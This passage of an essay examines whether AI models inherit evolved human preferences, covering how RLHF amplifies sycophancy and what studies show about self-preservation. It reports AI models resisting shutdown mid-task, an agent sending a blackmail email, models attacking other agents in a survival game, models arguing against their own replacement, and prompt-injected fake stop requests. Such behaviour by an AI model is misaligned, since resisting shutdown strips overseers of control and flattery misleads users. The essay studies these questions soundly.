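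Heylighen points out that a language model is active only while it processes an input, and that an upsetting exchange leaves no trace except in the record of the conversation. This describes a chatbot answering a single question fairly well, but developers now leave agents to work for hours, and much of an agent's input comes from its own actions. When an agent runs a test, gets an error message and tries again, its earlier failures are still on record. In one long coding session that Anthropic's researchers examined, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noted that it had used 501,000 tokens and still had tasks left.

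Heylighen notes that deleting the record would remove the trace, but an agent needs its record to finish its task. An acquired preference can therefore last long enough to do harm, even though none of this gives the agent a metabolism or a need to survive. Alex, for example, took only minutes to send a threatening email.

Heylighen makes one exception to the reassuring conclusion. If AI agents could copy themselves with variations, selection would favour the copies that spread most successfully. The agents might then evolve inherent values and compete with people for electricity.

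### Imitation and reward

Byrnes agrees that a model trained to imitate people will tend to share their restraint, but doubts that the restraint would last in much more capable systems. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), Byrnes argues that only two ways of finding effective actions work in practice for an AI. It can copy what a skilled person would do, or search for whatever achieves its objective.

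Pretraining makes copying easy because the token a model predicts is also the token it can output. People can't learn like this, because there's no simple way to turn a prediction of what they'll hear someone say into the throat and tongue movements needed to say it themselves. A language model therefore acquires human motives differently from humans, and it behaves considerately because considerate people wrote much of the text it was trained on.

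A system that searches for results has no such example to follow. Byrnes warns that reward tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying", unless programmers find a way to prevent this. In people, evolved social instincts prevent it.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) examine six arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and explain why they think each one fails. Byrnes could accept their reasoning and still worry, because developers also train language models with rewards.

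Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years to show how the human influence might fade. To make the kind of progress human civilisation has made, the models would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. Byrnes claims that this choice would have to depend on what gets results, and that what the models had learned from human text would gradually matter less.

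One commenter objected that most people don't become ruthless, even though they also pursue results over long periods, often very effectively. A model that began by imitating people might keep their social motives while it learned from experience. Byrnes replied that language models are much better at imitating what people know at a given time than how people keep learning.

Byrnes also held that language models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, and that imitation could never take them far beyond human knowledge. AI systems have since settled mathematical conjectures that people had failed to, so either imitation can take models further than Byrnes thought, or reward already contributes more to their abilities. If reward is responsible, describing a model as a mixture of human authors may become a less accurate way to predict what it does, since rewards can favour text that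 no human author would have written. Marks and colleagues had not noticed this happening during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they were relying on impressions, not measurements.

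## How human ratings add the raters' own preferences

Human preferences enter a language model a second time when raters compare its answers. A rater may know little about the subject, be tired, or simply enjoy an answer that is kind about somebody's poem, and a single click records the combined effect.

### From clicks to a trained model

The reward model gives each answer A a score r(A). Developers adjust it until the scores predict the raters' clicks as well as possible, using this formula:

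P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the logistic function of r(A) − r(B). Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer 73%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%.

When developers then train the language model towards high scores, they also penalise it for moving far from its starting point, because a model that pursued scores alone could drift towards strange answers that the reward model happens to overrate. In the ideal case, the result is

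π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the probability of answer y before this training, π(y) is its probability afterwards, and ∝ means "is proportional to". β sets the strength of the penalty, so a smaller β lets the scores change the model more.

Suppose a user asks about a business plan with a serious flaw. One answer points out the flaw and another praises the plan. The flattering answer is 0.5 worse on its merits, but raters add 1.0 to its score because they enjoy flattery, so it leads by 0.5 and wins 62% of comparisons. The table shows how training changes a model that initially gave the flattering answer 10% of the time.

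| Training | Raters who enjoy flattery | Raters unmoved by flattery |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| β = 1 | 15% | 6% |
| β = 0.1 | 94% | 0.07% |

When a modest majority of raters prefers a behavior, strong training makes the model show it almost every time. A model that copied the raters would flatter only 62% of the time.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this result. Training makes a behaviour more common when answers that show it have a higher average exp(r/β) than answers that don't. The final rate also depends on how common the behaviour was before training. If the model had flattered only once in 10,000 answers, the same training at β = 0.1 would raise the rate to about 1.5%. A model that almost always gets the facts right before training is therefore fairly safe, because there are few wrong answers for training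 to reinforce.

Training may increase flattery even when raters dislike its crude forms. Suppose 90% of flattering answers are tactful and beat an honest answer 60% of the time, while the other 10% grovel and lose 99% of the time. The average score for flattery is then slightly below the score for honesty. Very weak training would slightly reduce flattery, but training at β = 0.1 would raise it from 10% to about 85% of all answers, and nearly all of it would be tactful.

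### Which of the raters' tastes evolved

Several tastes that could affect ratings have a plausible evolved basis. In a small group, agreement and deference from others were signs of good standing, which brought help and allies. Warmth helps people tell a friend from someone indifferent. Confidence is a rough guide to knowledge when a listener can't check the facts. If the inborn reward for approval that Byrnes proposes exists, it would explain why people enjoy being agreed with.

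However, a hired rater usually isn't the person the answer flatters. Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour a supportive answer that saves the user's face, even when they don't share the user's belief. That would fit an evolved tendency to sympathise. Raters may also share the user's mistake and prefer the answer that agrees with them. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if so, the bias should be strongest when people rate the answers to their own questions, as chatbot users do when they click on a thumbs-up.

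A preference for long answers or bullet points is harder to trace to natural selection, because humans did not evolve reading formatted text. Raters may take length as a sign of effort, and one could speculate that people evolved to value effort. But raters could also have learned the preference from school essays, so the evolutionary explanation adds little.

Raters' taste in words is a clearer example of a preference with no obvious evolved basis. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) compared how two versions of Meta's Llama model continued scientific abstracts. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the post-trained version used it 51.4 times. The researchers then asked 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of abstracts of about the same length. They preferred the version with more of the words that the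 post-trained model overused 52.4% of the time.

That preference is tiny, and the researchers discarded nearly half of the possible ratings, mostly because participants failed attention checks. But under the formula, even a small preference could matter. If a style wins 52.4% of comparisons, its implied lead is about 0.1, which at β = 0.1 would raise its share from 10% to over 22%. A habit that appears in millions of answers may therefore begin as a preference too weak for any rater to notice, and the model's users may not share it.

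### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by endorsing a false belief. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested. They also found that, with truthfulness and other qualities held equal, human raters comparing answers were more likely to choose one that matched the user's beliefs.

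During training on such preferences, one large model gave increasingly biased feedback on users' work and changed more of its answers to suit users' beliefs, but showed no clear trend in repeating users' mistakes. Ratings may therefore explain some forms of sycophancy better than others. A model could learn from pretraining to go along with mistakes, because human writers often continue from a premise without correcting it.

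Later work found the problem in more consequential settings. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues in which models complied with illogical medical requests up to 100% of the time. In another study, by Cheng and colleagues, models endorsed whichever side of a moral conflict the user presented. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite accounts that attribute such problems to giving too much weight to short-term signals of users' preferences.

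Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score sycophantic answers above corrections. They took factual questions and either added a user's wrong suggestion or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the answers that agreed scored higher on average.

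The reward models therefore favoured the truth on most prompts but the error on a substantial minority. When the researchers generated several answers and kept the one with the highest score, generating more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreement scored higher and reduced it on the others. The agreeing answers came from a model instructed to agree, so the 30–40% figure may not hold for an assistant in ordinary use.

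Using a single score makes the problem harder to fix. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) suggests that such a score mixes raters' dissatisfaction with errors and with social discomfort. A model could receive a low score for getting the facts wrong or for being too blunt, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

Developers can subtract a penalty whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement. In the business-plan example it is 0.5, which would leave flattery at 10%. A penalty of 1.0 would match the effect of raters unmoved by flattery, but developers can't work out that number from the comparisons alone. They would also need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when a model agrees through tone or by leaving something out.

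### Whether the base model matters more

A reward model's preferences come from its pretraining as well as from its raters. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining a language model to produce scores, so it starts with whatever that model learned from text. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as what, in one word, is the greatest thing ever.

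In earlier work, some of the same researchers found that a Gemma-based reward model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love". A Llama-based model that the same developer trained on the same comparisons scored "Freedom" highest. The new study found a similar difference across 54 versions of the questions. Gemma-based models gave higher scores to words about relationships, while Llama-based ones gave higher scores to words about individual achievement. The pretrained language models already differed in the same way before reward-model training.

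Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on identical comparisons. In a run with about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the reward models built on Llama and Gemma narrowed at first but stopped narrowing about a third of the way through. Other runs suggested that removing most of the difference takes roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen still differed from both others after 100,000. These tests used short answers, so they are weak evidence about how the reward models would judge a page of advice. They do show that a score meant to reflect raters' preferences can partly reflect the text its base model was trained on.

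Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, reached a similar conclusion using a psychological model of politeness. A friend has baked a cake that deserves one star and asks how it tasted. The speaker can choose among eight replies, such as "amazing" or "not amazing". The psychological model explains the choice as a weighted sum of three aims:

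utility = *w*₁ × informing the listener + *w*₂ × pleasing the listener + *w*₃ × appearing to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness

People who want to be both honest and kind tend to give indirect answers such as "not amazing". Researchers estimated the weights on such goals that best explained each language model's replies. They tracked these weights over eight training runs, one for each combination of two starting models (Llama and Qwen), two sets of comparisons and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The weight on informing the listener was higher for Qwen than for Llama with either set of comparisons, and the two models' weights did not converge.

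The comparisons still had an effect. Training on human ratings that emphasised harmlessness led to more weight on pleasing the listener than training on AI-generated ratings that emphasised truthfulness and following instructions. Both starting models had already had some post-training, so the differences between them may not all come from pretraining. Itzhak and colleagues' experiments on cognitive biases suggest the same.

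The politeness model also describes sycophancy more exactly. When Murthy and colleagues told commercial models to make someone feel good, the models put heavy weight on *appearing* kind but little on informing or actually pleasing the listener. They also changed their behaviour more than people do when given the same aim.

A model can learn more from comparisons than its developer intends. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026) tried to train eight models towards each of 15 values, including honesty, creativity and deception. For each value, they selected comparisons in which only one answer expressed it and always labelled that answer as the preferred one. The share of texts expressing the chosen value rose from under 2% to 5–11% in the three base models. In models that had already been through post-training, it rose only from about 3% to 4%,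 unless a prompt also told them to express the value.

Models trained on one value often expressed related values more too. For example, those trained on justice also talked more about fairness. With training and prompting together, all 15 values made models more inclined to validate users and express empathy. Even deception had this effect, so the cause may be something the comparisons share. Training for creativity made models more willing to carry out harmful requests than training for violence or deception did. Arora and colleagues also cite work by Ibrahim and colleagues in which training models to be warmer made them more sycophantic and less accurate. If people evolved to like warmth, rewarding it may reduce accuracy even when no rater prefers a false answer.

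### Training on an audience's approval

A company can also train a model on what customers buy or what readers click. El and Zou (2025) simulated this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts. GPT-4o mini played 20 members of the public, who commented on two versions of each text and chose between them. They then trained each writing model on the version most of the audience preferred. In one variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

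Training generally made the texts more popular, although Qwen's sales pitches hardly improved. It also made most kinds of harmful content more common, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The table shows how often another model, GPT-4o, detected each problem before and after training with comments.

| Problem | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
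| Populist rhetoric in campaign messages | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% |
| False information in campaign messages | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Encouraging harmful behaviour in posts | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% |
| False information in posts | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed "defender of our Constitution" into an attack on the "radical progressive left". People's appetite for news about enemies may well have evolved, and an audience with that appetite would favor the second change. But the audience in this experiment was a language model, so the experiment tested a model's imitation of human taste.

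El and Zou checked one result with people, who chose the trained Llama's sales pitches over the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This shows that the gain in appeal carried over to people. It doesn't show that people liked the false claims, since only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches misrepresented anything. Training may have made the writing livelier while also adding a few false claims.

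In *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, Mattsson (2025) uses mathematics from evolutionary biology to study how a biased judge affects training. Two groups of models compete for a judge's approval, and each model behaves well or badly. When one behaves well and the other badly, the judge picks the good one, with occasional errors. When both behave well, the judge must choose on other grounds. For example, a rater comparing two correct answers to a mathematics problem might reward brevity or an authoritative voice. Within each group, strategies that win more often than average become more common, as successful traits do in a population.

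If the judge is fair, both groups end up behaving well. Suppose instead that the judge makes errors 5% of the time and, when both models behave well, picks the one from the favoured group 98% of the time. Against a well-behaved opponent from the favoured group, a model from the other group wins 2% of the time if it behaves well and 5% if it behaves badly. Training therefore pushes the other group towards bad behaviour, while the favoured group keeps behaving well.

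Mattsson reports the same outcome when the judge also favours that group's bad answers. With the payoffs in the paper, though, a favoured model facing a bad opponent would then win 98% of the time by behaving badly and 95% by behaving well, so the groups would keep changing rather than settle. Both versions require an extreme bias. With a mild preference for one group's style, both groups would still do better by behaving well, so the paper's model is more useful as a warning than as a description of ordinary RLHF.

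### Telling values from mistakes

Raters in the business-plan example gave the flattering answer a lead of 0.5. They would have made the same choices if flattery had not swayed them and they had sincerely judged praise to be the better answer by 0.5, so a developer cannot tell from the comparisons which explanation is true.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that this problem is general. It describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any R, some planner produces the observed behaviour, so even knowing what someone would do in every possible situation isn't enough to find out what they want.

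A rater who always picks the flattering answer might want flattery and choose well. The rater might also hate flattery and reliably pick the worst option, or want nothing and pick flattering answers automatically.

Most people would reject the last two explanations as absurd, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations, doesn't justify doing so. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Reversing both the wants and the planner leaves behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to that length. The program for the explanation that a person wants to do whatever they in fact do is also about as short as any explanation's program can be.

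They argue less formally that a sensible account of human wants would be longer than these empty ones, because it must include the size of each bias. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. This argument is weaker than the proofs, because human behaviour is complicated and a long account of wants and mistakes might still be the shortest way to generate it. Even then, an equally short account with everything reversed would generate the same behaviour.

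Many biases could be sensible shortcuts for the ancestral environment, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would supply the missing information only if people aimed roughly at evolutionary fitness, which they don't. In Rayo and Robson's model, a person who stores too little food for a longer winter is making a mistake only if the goal is fitness.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and errors all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share *normative assumptions* about what counts as a reasonable want or a mistake, which can't be learned from observation alone. In a follow-up essay, *humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong gives examples: someone who turns red, shouts at you and punches you is probably angry with you, and a drunk person is worse than usual at carrying out long-term plans. Another follow-up, *normative assumptions need not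 be complex*, argues that a simple assumption can pick out a very complicated set of wants.

Developers could therefore build such assumptions into an AI, but the assumptions may fail in unfamiliar situations. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning* calls human preferences "a series of evolutionary kludges" and predicts that programmers will have to keep adding assumptions as new cases arise.

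RLHF's logistic formula assumes that each choice reflects the rater's real preference plus random error, so it counts any systematic mistake as something the rater values. A penalty for agreeing with false beliefs changes that assumption. Few people would object when the false belief is about arithmetic. The right approach is less clear when a nervous beginner shows a chatbot a first poem and raters prefer the gentler of two honest answers. That preference might be a weakness for pleasant words or a considered view about how to treat beginners, and developers have to choose between these interpretations before deciding whether to train it out.

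## Self-preservation and dominance: copied from people or derived from goals?

Raters who enjoy flattery will reward it, but they have little reason to reward a chatbot for resisting shutdown. Some models have resisted shutdown in tests anyway, as the email assistant Alex did when it used blackmail. They may have copied the wish to survive from human writing, or they may avoid shutdown because it would stop them finishing a task. Competition between AI systems might also favour systems that are hard to switch off. Or the tests may be misleading, and ordinary training may produce no drive for self-preservation.

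### Four explanations

In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley argues that AI systems copy self-preservation from people. He says a base model learns the survival instinct found throughout human writing and reproduces it in the characters it generates. If a chatbot schemes when it learns it will be replaced, he presumes that later training has failed to suppress that instinct.

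The explanation that models copy self-preservation from people can fit almost any result. Human writing includes people who beg for their lives and people who throw themselves on grenades, so a model could be copying people whether it resists shutdown or accepts it. To test the explanation, researchers have to specify in advance which kinds of people a model will resemble, and when.

An AI that had never read about death might still avoid it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, quote a 2008 prediction by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that AIs will have "a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless someone explicitly builds them otherwise. The philosopher David Thorstad sets out the reasoning, which starts from a thesis of Nick Bostrom's, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026):

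1. For many goals and many situations, an agent is more likely to achieve its goal if it survives.
2. Agents with those goals are therefore likely to try to survive.
3. Avoiding shutdown is part of surviving, so they are likely to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad objects that step 2 doesn't follow if an agent has several goals. A robot that wants to fetch coffee and also wants to respect its owner's wishes has a reason to stop when the owner tells it to. Whether it stops depends on how much weight it gives each goal, which the argument doesn't specify. Thorstad also describes a dog that picks up something disgusting on a walk and drops it when asked. The dog wants to eat it unless its owner objects, and an AI might likewise want to continue a task unless someone objects.

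Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, argues that competition will produce drives for self-preservation and dominance. AI systems meet the basic conditions for natural selection, since there are many models, some succeed in the market, and new models inherit features from successful old ones. Selection tends to produce selfish creatures. Hendrycks therefore expects companies and governments competing with each other to end up with AIs that deceive people and seek power.

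Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet these conditions, but point out that dogs meet them too. Breeders decide which dogs reproduce, and have mostly favoured friendly ones. In the same way, people at OpenAI decided what to build and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by fighting off other models and copying itself. Developers also borrow ideas from rivals and make large planned changes, so the history of AI looks less like a family tree than a wild species' history does.

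Fierce competition needn't change this. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safe flights and regulators insist on them. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft, since it has so many uses and its designers understand it poorly. But people bred tame animals long before anyone knew about DNA.

A selfish AI might pretend to be tame so that people keep it. Boudry and Friederich reply that this assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but the selfishness could instead come from copying people or from the AI's goals, and Boudry and Friederich explicitly leave the argument from goals aside. They do agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "go feral" and copy themselves without human control, selection could well favour those that resist being switched off.

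Boudry (2025) acknowledges in *The Selfish Machine* that the comparison with domestic animals is awkward, because thousands of years of breeding have not removed their instinct to survive. Cattle and sheep are far more docile than their wild ancestors, but they still kick and bleat when in distress. If language models start out with a similar instinct from human text, selecting useful ones might make them polite without making them indifferent to shutdown. Boudry and Dearnaley both illustrate the ideal with a Douglas Adams character, a cow that wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to the diners, but no farmer has bred such an animal.

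### What to look for

The four explanations make different predictions, at least in their simplest forms.

| Explanation | In base models | Belongs to | With more reinforcement learning | When survival doesn't help the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | Present in human characters | The persona | No particular reason to grow | Persists |
| Goals | Weak without a goal to pursue | Whatever pursues the goal | Grows | Disappears |
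| Competition | Absent at first | Whatever gets copied | Grows over generations of models | Persists |
| Domestication | Absent | Neither persona nor network | Stays absent | Stays absent |

The last column depends on why an AI preserves itself. People still want to live after they have finished their work, so a fear of death copied from them should outlast the task. An AI that preserves itself only to finish its task should stop doing so once the task is done. If the drive comes from competition, it serves the system's own spread, so it should remain whatever the task.

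Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it should strengthen any tendency to remove obstacles. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, researchers at Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, suggest that training on mathematics and coding has this effect. More than one explanation could be true. Dearnaley, for example, expects reinforcement learning to strengthen a drive that models first learned from text.

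### Agents that can starve

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* tested eight models in a version of Sugarscape, a simulation in which agents move around a grid looking for food. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying still used 1, and an agent that ran out of energy died. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. Each could share its energy with the other or kill the other and take its energy.

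GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials of each kind. When the researchers added a sentence saying the agent was a player in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell to 17% and Gemini 2.5 Flash's fell to zero, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's stayed at 50%.

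GPT-4o attacked less when the danger was only a game, which the paper suggests reflects a genuine survival instinct. But if one sentence can change the behaviour this much, the behaviour may come from the character that the prompt evokes. The prompt also asked each agent to describe its "thoughts and feelings", which encourages the model to write as a creature with something to lose.

It also listed killing among the available actions, which might have suggested the idea to the models. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that this matters much. In its tests, models under threat behaved riskily about as often after the risky options were removed from the prompt.

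In a different Sugarscape test, agents were told to fetch treasure from the north. On a safe route, seven of the eight models always complied. When poison lay in the way, compliance fell to 33% for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, but stayed at 100% for GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The agents that held back may have given up no treasure they could have reached, although their behavior looks like a fear of death that overrides the task. The prompt warned agents that they would die soon after stepping into the poison, and the fully compliant models got only about half as far north as they did on the safe route, possibly because the poison killed them on the way. A strong instinct to survive is also hard to reconcile with the behavior of the agents that walked in.

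### Shutdown in the middle of a task

In 2025, Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade asked 13 models to solve mathematics problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would shut it down. By Thorstad's account, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown and answered further problems 88–95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to allow shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when they told it that shutdown took priority over everything else.

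Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined a similar set-up, mainly with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The table shows how often the model complied immediately in 1,000 runs of each version.

| What the model was facing | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown before it could finish the problems | 7% |
| The same, with advance notice that it must allow shutdown | 84% |
| The same, with a clear statement that shutdown matters more than the problems | 100% |
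| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it and its machine will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown after it had finished the problems | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted any delay as non-compliance, even looking around before complying, so Gemini's 7% compliance rate doesn't mean that it sabotaged the other 93% of runs. With the clear statement, o3 and o4-mini also complied every time.

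The warning about replacement is the most informative test of whether self-preservation was copied from people. A character afraid of death should resist more when told that a newer model will replace it, but none of the three models did. The argument from goals predicts the perfect compliance seen after the problems were finished. But Gemini's reasoning sometimes raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle, so it may not have treated the shutdown as having real consequences.

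Google DeepMind concluded that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance to shutdown better than a survival drive does. A commenter objected that avoiding shutdown to finish a task is exactly what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and that a clear instruction merely outweighs it. Another replied that such reasoning about one task differs from a general habit of self-preservation, for which the experiment gave no evidence. The first commenter expected AIs to reason this way more generally as they noticed that survival helps with more and more tasks.

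Both sides can therefore accept that the task caused the resistance. They disagree about how far the same reasoning will spread in more capable systems, and an experiment with one kind of task can't settle that. Google DeepMind also found that Palisade's clearer instructions worked less well than its own, and acknowledged that models might have a mild preference for survival.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", which describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability that models have the drive. None of the studies closely resembled real use.

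*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), a larger test on newer models, partly fills that gap. The researchers inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents at work, including sessions with real software developers. They gave seven models six kinds of request at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 tests. The models could check whether a request came from the operator.

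Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on the developers' sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not exceed 1.1% on any set.

In a smaller set of runs where the models couldn't verify the request, Fable 5's rate on the command-line tasks rose from zero to 23% and Qwen's to 47.5%. Caution about impostors could explain some of this. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files the agents had to read, Gemini obeyed 26 of 32, but Fable 5 obeyed only one and Qwen none. A careful model will look dangerous on a test that doesn't separate caution from self-preservation.

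Some models kept working after confirming that a request was genuine. When their output included a reason, it was often that the task came first or was nearly finished. Kimi K3 treated a warning about its budget as a reason to hurry, writing, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Across all three sets, models resisted least when the message said that the task had been cancelled, which left nothing to finish. This favours the argument from goals, though another model sorted the stated reasons, and those reasons may not be the real causes.

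### Persona or network

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, had 23 models decide whether to replace an AI system with one that scored slightly better. Each model judged the same 1,000 cases twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed successor. The researchers counted how often a model voted against replacement as the system in use but for it as the successor.

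Thirteen of the models did this in more than 40% of cases. They warned about the cost and risk of switching when they played the old system, but dismissed the same concerns when they played the new one. The preference changed with the role the prompt assigned, which suggests that it belongs to the persona. The models might also have simply been arguing for their assigned side, as a lawyer would, without any drive to preserve themselves.

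Grok 4 Fast, without extended reasoning, had the highest rate, at 78%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest, at 3.5%. In a version with real models' names and scores, Claude usually agreed to step aside for almost any challenger, including some with worse scores. Migliarini and colleagues suspect that safety training has overcorrected Claude. It may be the closest thing yet to Adams's cow, and it shows developers can train a model to be very willing to step aside, at least in a written test.

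These tests don't support the prediction that reinforcement learning strengthens the drive, but they don't refute it either. A version of Qwen3-30B trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length had a rate of 33%, against 77% for the ordinary version. Longer reasoning alone could explain the difference. When the researchers switched off extended reasoning in the smaller Qwen3-8B, without retraining it, its rate rose from 42% to 86%. Reasoning may also help a model detect that it is being tested and give the answer the testers appear to want.

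In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested what pretraining contributes by training four small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI in their training data. One was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs behaved badly for one model and well for the other. Tice and colleagues then asked each base model to act as an AI assistant and choose between a good action and a bad one, such as avoiding shutdown, gaining resources or deceiving people.

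| What the base model read about AI | Bad choices, familiar topics | Bad choices, new topics |
|---|---|---|
| The usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Very little | 31% | 22% |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The invented documents covered the familiar topics but not the new ones. Both models then received the same further training and were tested with a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. On familiar topics, the model first trained on ordinary text still chose badly 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model first trained on text about well-behaved AIs.

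A model choosing at random between two options would score 50%, so 45% is weak evidence that the first model had any drive. The fall to 9% is much stronger evidence that training text can shape how a model acts when it plays an AI. The score combines self-preservation with other kinds of misbehaviour, and the further training didn't include reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics.

The results complicate Dearnaley's explanation, because a model playing an AI seems to draw on training text about AIs as well as text about people. Novelists may have given fictional machines a human fear of death, in which case the evolved preference reaches the model indirectly. But researchers have also written extensively about why a rational machine would resist shutdown, and a model trained on their work could repeat their conclusion without reasoning from any goal of its own.

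In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, the self-preservation that researchers trained into the model was strongest when the training answers gave the model a personal stake, not just practical reasons such as unfinished work. This result fits a drive that comes with a character better than one that follows from practical reasons alone.

Goals also don't easily explain why a model would protect others. Fortune (2026) reports a University of California study in which models acted to preserve other models. They may have learned this pattern from human concern for loved ones.

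### Dominance and status

Someone can want to live without wanting to be in charge. Breeding has separated the two in domestic cattle, which mostly do as people want but still struggle when their lives are in danger. A model's resistance to shutdown is therefore weak evidence that it seeks power over anyone.

The argument from goals extends easily to resources, because money and computing power help with many tasks, but less easily to status. An AI might seek a high rank if rank brought it resources or obedience, but it would have no reason to enjoy the rank itself. People often enjoy it, so a model that copied them might compete for a title that was useless to it. Hendrycks's argument implies that AIs will develop a drive for dominance if selection among them is blind, while Boudry and Friederich expect developers to select against it.

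The survival experiments provide little evidence about any of this. The Sugarscape attacks happened when both agents were starving, and the attacker gained energy. In a separate run with plenty of food, GPT-4.1-mini's agents mostly stopped moving once they had enough energy and could no longer reproduce, although GPT-4o's kept exploring. Tice and colleagues included questions about seeking power, but their overall score combines those with the other questions.

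Migliarini and colleagues provide a better clue, because they also had models judge the same cases as a neutral outsider. Models playing the successor mostly agreed with the outsider, and the bias came mainly from models playing the system in use. If the bias came from a goal of getting ahead, models playing the successor should have oversold themselves too. Describing the other system as a competitor raised the bias of the two Qwen3-30B versions by only about 5 percentage points, and for the reasoning version this was well within the variation between runs.

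Losing or winning a job is still different from ruling over others or being admired. A more direct test would offer a model a higher rank that brought no resources or help with its task, and see what the model would give up for that rank.

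## Which social and bodily preferences carry over

A model that gave something up for a title that brought no benefits would be acting on a preference that had lost its purpose. Other evolved preferences also depended on conditions that rarely apply to models, such as having relatives, meeting the same people again, or being able to starve.

### Kin care

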